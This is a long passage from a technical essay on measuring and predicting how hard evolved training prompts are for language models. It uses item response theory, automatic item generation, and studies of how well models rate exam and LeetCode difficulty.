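The same goes for how the developer collects the answers. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models on two MMLU leaderboards. The first leaderboard recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the second recorded whether its chosen answer was right. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6, and less to each of the others, scores 0.6 on the first and 1 on the second. The models tended to look more able on the second leaderboard, and most of the overall difference disappeared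 when Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices. If a developer samples answers at random in early rounds and takes only the most probable answer in later ones, some of the apparent change in difficulty will come from that switch.

### Forty models or forty copies

A panel needs models that might either pass or fail the prompts. Suppose all 40 models had an ability of 2 instead of 0. Each would pass the seed in the example 98% of the time, and the standard error of its difficulty would be about 1.2 logits. About half the time, all 40 would pass, and the best-fitting b would be minus infinity unless the program had a rule to keep it finite. A panel of today's best models would have this problem with many of Alpaca's simple requests, making the estimated gain from the first round nearly worthless. Zhou and colleagues added four weaker models to their eight strong ones because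 most questions would be easy for the strong models.

Takayama and Shimizu point out that sampling the same model again reduces the noise in its score without adding a test taker. In their simulations, the error in an item's estimated difficulty shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Wang and colleagues took 40 answers per prompt from each of their nine models, 360 in all. If these came from 360 independent test takers with chances of success near 0.6, the standard error would be 0.11, but they measure only how those nine models do on the prompt.

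The reason is that models have particular strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this by extending the Rasch model to place models and questions in a shared space, where the distance between them also affects the chance of success. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's aptitude for a given prompt typically differs by 0.8 logits from what its general ability would predict. Averaging over nine models reduces the resulting error only to 0.8/√9, or 0.27. Combined with the sampling error of 0.11, the total is about 0.29, hardly better than the 0.32 from 40 different models that answer once each. Even 400 samples from each of the nine models wouldn't bring it below 0.27.

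Forty models with different names aren't necessarily 40 distinct test takers either. Paquin and Jain used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 of them were distinct, and they covered only 50 combinations of base family and size. When the 1,000 were split at random, the difficulties estimated from the two halves correlated at 0.992, and Paquin and Jain concluded that the choice of models introduced little error. That conclusion seems too strong, because both halves contained the same families. The high correlation mainly shows that the result would hold for another sample from the same leaderboard. Their comparison of 99 older models with 606 newer ones is more informative. The difficulties from these two groups correlated at 0.83, whereas measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.97. A panel from 2023 would get the order of difficulty roughly right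 for later models, but with many exceptions.

### Prompts that favor a family of models

Testing programs have long checked whether a question is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability. They call this differential item functioning. For language models, the natural groups are families, such as Llama or Qwen. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, add a term to the log-odds for each pairing of question and family:

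log(P/(1 − P)) = (model's ability on this kind of question) + (question's easiness) + δ(question, family)

If δ is zero for every family, models of equal ability are equally likely to answer the question correctly, whatever their family. The gap between the highest and lowest δ measures how far the question is from this case.

These effects are common. Paquin and Jain sorted models into ten bands of ability and compared each family with Llama within each band. The differences were large enough to flag 30% of MMLU questions for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the smallest family effects. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, far more than with random halves.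 By the same logic, two prompts of nearly equal difficulty could swap places if a developer changed the families on the panel.

A more specific problem with evolved prompts is that a model wrote them. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models each generate a benchmark and compared the results with human-made benchmarks. A model's score relative to the average of the seven was typically 0.10 higher on its own mathematics questions than on the human-made ones, and 0.06 higher for language understanding. Most of this advantage (67% and 80%, respectively) came from wrong answer keys, because a model tends to make the same mistake when writing the key and taking the test. The rest came from the choice of subject and the style of wording. Similarly, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that in translation, each model came first on the benchmark it had generated.

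If the rewriting model also supplies the reference answers, its relatives on the panel could thus do well for the wrong reason. An independent marker removes the largest part of the advantage, but not the part due to subject and wording. Even a small remaining advantage matters for late rounds. Suppose 10 of the 40 panel models belong to the generator's family and have an advantage of 0.4 logits on evolved prompts but none on the human-written seeds. This lowers the estimated difficulty of the evolved prompts by about 0.1, more than the third round added in the example. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce this bias, since it is the same in all of them.

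The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests grammar among other things, selected its questions using a panel with models from five companies. It also rescored models on questions selected without the panel member from their own family. Meta's models gained 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. Some prompt evolution methods similarly keep the rewrites that a particular model fails. These rewrites will look too hard if the panel includes models from the same family. In either case, it is a good idea to estimate difficulty with and without the families involved in making the prompts.

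### Difficulty from the text alone

Calibrating a new prompt means running the whole panel on it. For a collection of 250,000 evolved prompts, 40 models would have to write ten million answers. Truong and colleagues propose what they call amortized calibration to avoid most of this. They convert each question's text, together with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers with Llama-3-8B, and fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from those numbers. The panel's answers are needed to fit the formula, but afterward a new question costs almost nothing. The predicted difficulties were about as good as the traditional ones at forecasting which answers would be correct. (They also used the predictor to train a question generator.)

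Paquin and Jain's results are much less encouraging. Within MMLU, numbers from a smaller text encoder accounted for only about 13% of the variation in difficulty, and the question's subject alone accounted for as much. The contrast is probably partly due to the mix of questions. It can be easy to tell from a question's text which of 22 datasets it comes from, and some datasets are far harder than others, so a formula can predict difficulty well by recognizing the type of question.

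The seed and its descendants in a chain of rewrites are usually about the same topic, so a predictor that relies on topic would give them all similar difficulties. One that relies on length would predict a rise in difficulty every round, whether or not there was one. The method could still be useful for evolved prompts if a developer fitted the formula to a calibrated sample of them and tested it on unseen chains. The developer would need to check the gain within each chain, because a high correlation over the whole collection wouldn't be enough.

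Truong and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that questions are harder for a model the less they resemble its training text. If they are right, Evol-Instruct's in-breadth operation has conflicting aims, because it is meant to produce a prompt on a rarer subject at the same difficulty.

### When there is no answer key

So far, each answer has either passed or failed. But most evolved prompts ask for an essay, a plan or some advice, which a judge has to score, often from 1 to 5. One could count a 4 or a 5 as a pass and use the Rasch model as before, though this would treat a 1 and a 3 as the same.

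The graded-response model keeps the whole scale. It gives each prompt a separate difficulty for each score above the lowest:

P(score of k or more) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Suppose a is 1, and a prompt's difficulty is 0.5 for a score of at least 4 and 2 for a score of 5. A model of ability 0 has a 38% chance of at least a 4 and a 12% chance of a 5, so its chance of exactly 4 is 26%. A rewrite can raise one of these difficulties and leave the others unchanged. For example, an extra constraint might make a 5 much rarer without making a 1 more common.

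*SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the closely related generalized partial credit model, which models the odds of each score against the score just below it. The paper applies it to short answers about reading passages, scored by a language model. On real students' answers, the scorer's agreement with human scorers was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such scoring errors carry over into the difficulty estimates because neither formula has a term for the scorer.

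Many-facet Rasch models do have one. For evolved prompts, the formula could be

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − b − ρ − τ_k

where ρ is the severity of the judge and τ_k is how hard it is in general to get from a score of k − 1 to k. Consider the third-round prompt from the example again, with simple pass-or-fail marks. A judge of severity 0 passes 60% of the answers. A judge of severity 0.5 passes 48% of the same answers. If the lenient judge marked the second round and the severe one marked the third, the developer would see an apparent gain of 0.58 logits, of which only 0.08 comes from the prompts. The model can separate the two only if the judges overlap, for instance by both marking a few hundred of the same answers. Without any overlap, a severe judge and a hard round look exactly alike.

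The correction also assumes that a judge is equally severe on every prompt. A judge that is stricter about long lists of constraints than about anything else would violate this assumption and bias the comparison between evolved prompts and their seeds, since evolved prompts have more constraints.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined what is left over in ratings after a many-facet model has accounted for severity. They took 1,600 summaries of news articles that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and had 17 open-weight language models rate them too. They fitted the many-facet model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. For each summary and quality, they then measured how far the ratings typically were from the fitted model's predictions, which they call residual hardness. It shows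 where judges are unpredictable even when the summary's quality and the judges' strictness are known, which is different from difficulty in the sense of b.

People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. But people and models hardly agreed about which cases were hard to judge, and the rank correlation of residual hardness was 0.09 in both comparisons. For consistency, which means that the article supports the summary's claims, 75% of cases were hard by this measure for the models and 51% for the people. The corresponding figures for coherence were 35% and 57%.

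None of the 17 judges had more than 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges may well be more predictable. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't correct a model judge's marks just by estimating its overall severity. Judging consistency means checking claims one by one against a source, and marking an answer to a prompt with six constraints is similar work. If model judges are erratic there too, some of the apparent difficulty of heavily evolved prompts will come from the difficulty of marking them.

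## Predicting difficulty from how a prompt was built

A panel can measure a prompt's difficulty only after dozens of models have answered it. Test designers have long tried to predict an item's difficulty from how they built it. Their field, automatic item generation, is the closest equivalent in testing to prompt evolution, although its procedures are usually exact enough for an ordinary computer program to follow.

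### Templates and sibling items

In *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, Gierl and Lai (2013) describe item generation in three steps. A test developer first writes an item model, a template that marks which parts of a question can change. The developer then lists the content that may go into each part, and a program fills in the template. One template can produce hundreds or thousands of items.

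*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example from sixth-grade mathematics. Ann has paid $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square meter, and the pupil has to find the length of a side. The area is 1,525/45, or 33.9 square meters, so the side is 5.8 meters. A program can change the payment and the price, which should leave the question about as hard as before. It can also make the lawn circular and ask for the radius, which requires the pupil to use π.

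The lawn's shape is a radical, a feature the designer changes to alter the difficulty. The payment is an incidental, a feature that should not affect the difficulty. Sidney Irvine introduced these terms in *Item Generation for Test Development*, a 2002 volume he edited with Patrick Kyllonen. Items with the same radicals form a family of siblings. If the incidentals don't affect difficulty, a testing program can calibrate a few siblings and use the rest without a field test, which accounts for most of the savings.

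But designers can easily mistake a feature that affects difficulty for an incidental one. If Ann had paid $1,620, the area would be 36 square meters and the side exactly 6, which many pupils could work out in their heads. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* reports that one number series was harder than its siblings, probably because its two interleaved sequences followed different rules, which the designers hadn't planned. In the other items, both sequences followed the same rule.

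In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) checked such assumptions. They wrote 48 item models for picture-based mathematics questions, generated 612 items, and gave them to samples of the 35,058 children who took Luxembourg's school tests in grades 1, 3 and 5. In one model, first-graders had to put objects in order of size. The researchers intended descending order to make the item harder and the choice of objects to have no effect on difficulty.

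They then asked whether one difficulty value for all items with the same features fitted the answers as well as a separate value for each item. On average, it did for 82% of the items from a model about numbers and 65% of those from a model about shapes. This is a good result, because the designers had planned nearly all of these features in advance. The pictures were more of a problem, changing the difficulty in six of the seven number models tested in grade 1, seven of eight in grade 3 and two of eight in grade 5. Sonnleitner and colleagues looked for a pattern in which pictures favored some groups of children, and found none.

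Evol-Instruct gives much less control over difficulty than this. Gierl and colleagues distinguish item models based on a strong theory, meaning a detailed account of what makes a task hard, from those based on experience and good examples. Strong theories exist for a few narrow tasks, such as mentally rotating shapes. Without one, they write, difficulty is "neither predictable nor easily controlled". Evol-Instruct has neither a strong theory nor a template. Its instruction to add a constraint doesn't specify which one, so the rewriting model might require an answer in under 200 words or one that never uses the letter e.

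### Adding up the effects

The usual way to predict an item's difficulty from its features is the linear logistic test model, which Fischer introduced in 1973. It keeps the Rasch model's formula for the chance of success and adds a second formula for the difficulty:

b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c

Each η (eta) is one feature's effect on difficulty, in logits, each q is the number of times the item uses that feature, and c is a constant. For evolved prompts, the features would be rewriting operations, and c could be the average difficulty of the seeds. If adding a constraint has an effect of 0.4, a prompt with two added constraints should be 0.8 logits harder than its seed.

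As it stands, the formula gives all siblings exactly the same difficulty. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, add an error term:

b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c + ε

The sum now predicts the average difficulty of a family, and ε is how far one sibling is from that average. When the spread in ε is small, the recipe largely determines a prompt's difficulty. If the spread is large, the recipe may still predict the average difficulty of a thousand prompts, but it is a poor predictor for any one of them.

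Sums of this kind can predict difficulty very well. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between predicted and observed difficulty. Those figures come from generators that produce tasks such as number series and figure puzzles, and the designers worked hard to control everything else that could affect difficulty.

Geerlings and colleagues analyzed the answers of 1,350 children to puzzles in which one figure changes into another and the child must apply the same change to a third. The test had 11 families of three items. Two radicals, the number of changes and the number of shapes, each added about 0.9 to the difficulty on a scale where the children's abilities have a standard deviation of 1. But the four easiest families had the same values on both radicals, so the sum of the radicals' effects gave all four a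 predicted difficulty of −1.43, while their actual difficulties ranged from −2.12 to −0.91. The predictions were clearly wrong for four of the ten families for which the researchers made them. The sum left out three other sources of difficulty that the test's designers had listed, including how closely the wrong options resemble the right one.

### Why a sum can miss

Rewriting operations can also interfere with one another. In an invented example, a developer applies three operations to each of 200 seeds, one of which is "Plan a menu for a dinner party". For this seed, one operation adds the constraint of using only cold dishes. Another adds a reasoning step, which is to explain how to time the cooking so that everything is ready at once. The third makes the request more specific by asking for a Spanish menu for six. The developer estimates each operation's effect from prompts that had only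 that operation, then calibrates prompts that had all three. The table gives average difficulties over the 200 seeds.

| Version | Sum of effects | Predicted b | Observed b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Constraint | 0.40 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Reasoning step | 0.70 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| More specific | 0.20 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| All three | 1.30 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

The prompts with all three operations are on average half a logit easier than predicted, which is too large a gap to be noise. If individual prompts scatter by 0.6 logits around the formula, because of measurement error and differences between rewrites, the standard error of the average gap is only about 0.12.

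The menu suggests a reason. Timing the cooking is hard when several dishes must come to the table hot together, but a cook can make cold dishes the day before. The constraint removes most of the difficulty that the reasoning step added. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the formula can include it as an extra term that applies only when both operations are present:

b = −1.50 + 0.40q₁ + 0.70q₂ + 0.20q₃ − 0.50q₁q₂

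This gives −0.70 for all three. A term chosen to fit a miss will always fit it, so the developer should also calibrate prompts with two operations. If the explanation is right, the constraint and the reasoning step together should give −0.90 instead of −0.40, and the other two pairs should match the simple sum. If all the pairs fall short of the simple sum, each further operation probably adds less than the one before, regardless of its type.

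Real generators need such terms only for some combinations. The model in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* has three, for fractions combined with different arithmetic operations, but none for two arithmetic operations in a row, where the simple sum was good enough.

A discard rule could produce the same error even if the operations don't interact. If the program drops any prompt that gets a short apology in response, it will probably drop more prompts with three operations than with one, and the remaining prompts will be easier than the sum predicts. To rule this out, the developer would have to calibrate the discarded prompts too. The sum can also underestimate difficulty. If one rewrite asks for cold dishes and the next asks for a hot soup, the prompt contradicts itself, and models will fail it far more often than the two effects would suggest.

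The effects also depend on who takes the test. In Luxembourg, having to carry a digit made addition problems significantly harder in grade 3 but not in grade 5, presumably because the older children had practiced it more. Sonnleitner and colleagues also found that some radicals affected boys and girls differently. Similarly, the effect of asking for a table could be large for a panel of models from 2023 and close to zero for one from 2026. A developer who reuses a published value of η assumes that the new panel resembles the old one.

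### A controlled test of rewriting operations

These ideas suggest a fairly simple experiment on evolved prompts. A developer would apply each operation separately to every seed, so that easy seeds can't make one operation look weaker than another. (Evol-Instruct's random choice of operation also balances the seeds on average, but after the first round it applies operations to prompts that have already changed in different ways.) The same panel would answer all the versions, and the developer would fit one model to all the answers.

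The experiment needs two controls. In the first, the rewriting model paraphrases the seed without changing the task. Any change in difficulty then comes from the rewording or from a model having written the new version. This control is especially important for old public seeds, because models' training data may include the original wording but not the paraphrase.

The second control is a paraphrase padded to the length of the real rewrites, with no new demands. The dinner-party seed might gain a sentence about how much the host is looking forward to Saturday. If the plain paraphrase is 0.2 logits harder than the seed, the padded one 0.3 and the version with a constraint 0.7, only 0.4 logits of the increase come from the constraint.

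The developer should also run each operation several times on each seed to produce siblings. Part of the spread among siblings is measurement error, which the developer can subtract. For instance, if the siblings' estimated difficulties have a variance of 0.35 and measurement error accounts for 0.12 of it, the true variance is 0.23, a standard deviation of 0.48 logits. If the operation adds 0.3 logits on average, and assuming a normal distribution, about 27% of its rewrites would be easier than a typical version of the same seed without the operation.

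Each seed has 29 prompts, made up of the original and four siblings for each of five operations and two controls. With 200 seeds and 40 models, the experiment needs 232,000 answers, a small fraction of the ten million needed to calibrate all of Evol-Instruct's output. It could detect an average effect of about 0.1 logits even if each operation's effect varied a good deal from seed to seed. For a fixed number of answers, adding more siblings is probably better than collecting more answers to each. In simulations by Geerlings and colleagues, estimates of the family averages were slightly better with 20 items per family than with 10, even though each item had half as many test takers.

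Nobody appears to have published this whole experiment on evolved prompts. The Luxembourg study has a similar design, with planned radicals, controlled changes of context and many siblings, but its items came from templates and children answered them. Studies that measure pass rates after each round of rewriting show whether the whole process works, but they cannot separate the effect of an operation from the effects of added length or new wording.

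### Aiming at a number

Some systems train a generator to produce questions of a requested difficulty and use a second model to judge whether it succeeded. They don't try to determine how each operation affects difficulty.

Truong and colleagues built a question generator using their difficulty predictor, a linear formula that estimates a question's difficulty from its text. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate existing benchmark questions, given a description of the dataset and a target difficulty. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the target. For each question, the generator writes 64 candidates, and the system keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average distance from the target was 0.12 logits in training and 0.15 in testing, nearly ten times smaller than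 with imitation alone.

An error of 0.15 is weak evidence that the generator learned to control difficulty, because choosing the best of 64 candidates would make almost any generator look precise. If a generator ignored the target and wrote questions whose predicted difficulties had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the closest of 64 candidates would miss a target in the middle of the distribution by about 0.02 on average, and a target two standard deviations from the middle by about 0.14.

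More importantly, the error is measured from the predictor's value, without any model having to answer the question. Real difficulties will miss the target by more, because the predictor makes mistakes too. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) give an idea of how large these mistakes can be under good conditions. They had 13.88 million student responses to 4,848 mathematics items from 970 item models. They fine-tuned a language model to imitate students at 20 ability levels and estimated the difficulties from its simulated answers. For item models not seen in training, the predictions correlated with the real difficulties at 0.85, with a typical error of 0.55. If a generator came within 0.15 of its target as measured by a predictor that accurate, the real miss would typically be about 0.57.

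Even that is probably optimistic for a generator trained against its predictor. Among 64 candidates, some will match the target only because the predictor is wrong about them, and reinforcement learning can teach the generator to write more such questions. Ormerod and Kim also kept all the siblings from one template on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the model couldn't do well just by recognizing a template. Developers who predict the difficulty of evolved prompts should likewise keep all the descendants of a seed on the same side.

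Truong and colleagues collected new answers to some of the generated questions. They produced two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one with the Llama generator and one with a Mistral version. They gave these and the original benchmark to 35 models, 27 for calibration and eight for testing, and had GPT-4 mark the answers. For the eight test models, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. For the 27 calibration models, the correlation was 0.96, but the generated questions were added to the original ones, so part of the agreement is guaranteed.

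These results about the models' abilities suggest that the new questions measure roughly the same thing as the old ones, which is useful for a benchmark. Truong and colleagues could have used the same answers to check whether questions with a target of 1 turned out harder than questions with a target of 0. They don't report that comparison, so it is still unknown whether the generator hits its targets.

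A model passes an AIR-Bench question if it doesn't carry out the unsafe request, so a hard question is one that many models comply with. One generated example is a repetitive request, in heavy dialect, for tips on starting a fire in a shed to be ready for hard times. If a request like this is harmless, helpful models will answer it, GPT-4 may mark them all as failing, and the question will seem very hard. Safety training on such prompts could teach a model to refuse reasonable requests.

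IDGen aims for prompts that discriminate between models rather than prompts that are difficult. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't show how hard a prompt is, because a prompt can sharply separate two weak models and still be far too easy for the model being trained.

### RIDE

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, come closer to prompt evolution, because their system rewrites existing questions and they tested the results on real models. They began with 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and estimated the questions' difficulties with the Rasch model. (They also added 400 simulated test takers, which slightly improved the fit but can't supply information that the 35 real ones lacked.)

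They first tried to predict difficulty directly from the text, but the typical error was above one logit with every method. They then trained a ranker to predict only which of two questions is harder. It reached an AUC of about 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite questions. Half of the reward was for rewrites that the ranker ranked as harder than the original, and half was for rewrites that GPT-5-mini judged correct.

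The ranker learned from pairs of different questions on the same topic, but rewriter training used it to compare a question with its own rewrite. It may not be equally accurate on both kinds of pair. It gave the untrained Qwen model's rewrites a 75% chance of being harder than their originals, and training raised this only to 80%. The trained rewriters also wrote longer text, which could explain some of the gain.

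The test used new versions of 30 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and 40 from the easier AMC. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 21.73% on average across 26 models. This drop is relative, so going from three correct answers to one counts as a 67% drop. For the 23 models whose scores they list, accuracy fell by an average of about 9 percentage points on each competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not fall on either, and GPT-5 solved two fewer of the 70 problems.

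The rewritten problems were therefore harder for most of the models, which a predictor's score alone can't establish. It is less clear that the ranker made them harder. Li and colleagues compared these rewrites with those of a model trained without the difficulty reward, but they did so by having GPT-5 read both and choose. They don't report whether the 23 models scored any higher on the rewrites produced without that reward. The original problems are also public, and a model that had memorized some of the answers would do worse on almost any rewrite.

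RIDE includes something close to a paraphrase control. Li and colleagues sorted the changes into six kinds and classed three (new wording, irrelevant information and different numbers) as superficial. More than 60% of the rewrites combined two or more kinds, so the effect of each kind is hard to estimate, but Li and colleagues also tested rewrites with only superficial changes. Accuracy fell from 80% to 68.6% on easy questions, from 68.6% to 55.7% on medium ones and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. In logits, the drops are roughly 0.61, 0.55 and 0.76.

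These are large effects for changes that shouldn't require any deeper reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile, and that the questions did not become harder in the ordinary sense. By a panel's standard they did become harder, since models failed them more often. The distinction matters to developers because training on awkward wording may make a model more reliable without teaching it more mathematics. An operation that lowers accuracy by 12 points may also have done no more than rewording would have. The comparison isn't a pure control, though, since different numbers can make a calculation harder, and the rewriter had been trained to look for changes that cause errors.

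One of RIDE's training examples shows how a rewrite can look harder but require less of the solver. The original question asks how many times someone must pick 10 marbles, with replacement, from a bag of 100 different marbles to have a 95% chance of seeing every one. The rewrite is about three times as long, raises the chance to 99%, and mentions the Poisson approximation and the union bound, which sound advanced. But it also gives the formula for the approximation and explains how to use it, so the solver only has to find the smallest n for which 100 × e^(−0.1n) is at most 0.01, which is 93. A solver who instead calculates the chance exactly gets 88, which is marked wrong.

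Before filtering, GPT-5 judged 42.5% of the trained model's rewrites correct, compared with 40% for the untrained model, even though half of the reward was for correctness. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 and then human checkers to remove faulty problems from the two competition sets, but relied on DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to filter the more than 10,000 training examples. If DeepSeek-V3.1 sometimes rejects sound problems because it can't solve them, the filter will remove more hard rewrites than easy ones, and the training set will be easier than the ranker's scores suggest.

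## Difficulty ratings by language models and people

Many developers label a prompt's difficulty by asking a model to rate it, because a rating takes one short reply, while calibration takes answers from dozens of models. Xu and colleagues, for example, had ChatGPT score their evolved prompts from 1 to 10. Such ratings can put prompts in the wrong order, or put them in the right order but place them all too low or too high on the scale.

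### GPT-4o and the LeetCode labels

LeetCode, a programming practice site, labels each of its problems Easy, Medium or Hard. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) gave GPT-4o the text of 1,825 problems and asked which label would fit the experience of an upper-intermediate programmer. GPT-4o matched the site's label 37.75% of the time. Giving every problem the same label, whichever of Easy or Medium was more common, would have matched at least 39% of the time, because 385 of the problems were Hard and the more common label must have covered at least half of the other 1,440.

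GPT-4o mostly rated the Hard problems too low. It called 321 of them (83%) Easy, 43 Medium and only 21 Hard.

Tabib and Deedar then had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems, modeled on 21 real ones, and rate those too. It rated 384 Medium and one Hard. They don't report anyone trying to solve the new problems, so Medium may be correct, and GPT-4o may have failed to write hard problems. Either way, it rated its own problems a level above most of the human-written Hard problems. A developer who used these ratings to compare human-written seeds with GPT-4o's rewrites could see higher ratings for the rewrites even if they were no harder.

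The test put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, though. Tabib and Deedar removed or paraphrased numeric details, including the limits on input size that often determine how hard a programming problem is. Finding two numbers in a list that add up to a given total is easy if the list has 100 numbers, because a program can try every pair. With ten million numbers there are about 50 trillion pairs, so the programmer needs a better method. GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning first. The generated problems may have kept their stated limits, since Tabib and Deedar mention removing only comments about difficulty from them. That could explain part of the shift from Easy to Medium.

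The comparison system, a classifier built from decision trees, matched 86% of the labels. But it was trained on LeetCode's labels and had access to each problem's numeric limits and acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass. An acceptance rate is close to a measured pass rate, so the 86% doesn't show how much anyone can learn about a problem's difficulty from reading it.

LeetCode's Easy, Medium and Hard problems also no longer differ much in difficulty for the strongest models. *PerfArena* (2026) tested models on 33 problems at each level, in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate was 100% on Easy and Medium problems and 99% on Hard ones, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 99% on Easy to 73% on Hard. Rating a Hard problem as Easy therefore misjudges its difficulty for LeetCode's users and GPT-5.4 mini, but is nearly right for GPT-6 Astra.

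### Putting exam questions in order

Exams test ratings better because their difficulty values come from real examinees' answers. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams, with the correct answers shown. The same models then took the exams, and Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their answers. The table gives rank correlations with difficulty for people, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column covers the third of the questions that people found hardest and gives the share that more than 90% of the models answered correctly.

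| Exam | Average rater | Best rater | Difficulty from models' answers | Hard for people, easy for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (USMLE) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 32% |

More capable models did not reliably rate difficulty better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 over the four exams, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and on SAT mathematics it scored 0.25 to GPT-4o's 0.55. The models also agreed with one another more than with the students, so a developer can't validate one model's ratings by checking them against another's.

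Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy can't identify why a student would struggle with it. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) includes an example of how this can happen, taken from the licensing exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Examinees must identify which condition in a woman's history rules out a copper contraceptive device. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The reasoning is short, but courses rarely teach the fact, and the woman's history includes several more familiar warning signs. A model that learned the fact in training can answer in one step despite the other signs.

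Telling a model to answer as a weak student barely changed its results. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical exam even rose slightly, from 95.2% to 96.0%. Averaging a model's ratings over several such roles helped. It raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, though Li and colleagues think this only smoothed out noise.

They also conclude that difficulty estimated from the models' answers matches human difficulty even less well than the models' ratings do. This is true when the answers are compared with the best raters, but the average rater does no better than the answers, as both average 0.28 over the four exams. The models were also too strong for their answers to rank the medical exam's questions by difficulty, since more than 90% of the models answered three quarters of them correctly.

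### Ranking and level

How well a model ranks questions by difficulty can be separate from how well it judges their overall level. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam, ENEM, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with the official difficulty values. With the best of up to eight ways of asking, each model's rank correlation with the official values was between 0.10 and 0.37. Every model rated the questions too easy on average, by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3, 1.8 for GPT-4o and roughly 1 for most of the others.

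Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings corrects this kind of error without changing their order. For o3, it cut the typical error from 3.53 points to 1.80 and left the rank correlation at 0.21. But 1.80 is still worse than 1.19, the error from giving every question the average difficulty, and none of the ten models beat that figure after the correction. Their ratings varied more than their accuracy justified, so a good correction would also pull them toward the average. If the ratings have a correlation of r with the true difficulties, the best straight-line correction leaves

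typical error = (standard deviation of the true difficulties) × √(1 − r²)

For ENEM, a correlation of 0.37 would reduce the error only from 1.19 to about 1.11, if we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87% of the error. A rating with that correlation is a weak guide to the difficulty of any one prompt, though it would order about two out of three randomly chosen pairs of prompts correctly if ratings and difficulties were normally distributed.

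Ratings that are consistently too high or too low cause the most problems when a developer sorts prompts into fixed categories. Wang and colleagues asked several GPT models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5 ranked the questions nearly as well as GPT-4.1, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.50, but it labeled only 39% of them correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 labeled no questions as hard, and it labeled 57% of the hard questions and 89% of the medium ones as easy. The newer GPT-5.4 correctly labeled about 5% of the hard questions.

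More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which was right 50% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and 40% at its highest. ConvBERT, a far smaller language model, reached a correlation of 0.63 after training on about a thousand questions of known difficulty, slightly above the 0.60 of GPT-4.1 at its best setting. This suggests that training on a modest calibrated sample can work as well as using a much larger model.

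Xiong and colleagues tried to correct the level of the ratings with better instructions. They asked 12 models to rate each medical question's difficulty relative to the rest of the exam, from 0 to 100, so a perfect rater would average about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on USMLE and 12 on PANCE. Its highest rating on the 201 USMLE questions was 68, so a developer who kept only questions rated above 80 would have discarded them all, including the 41 that belonged above 80.

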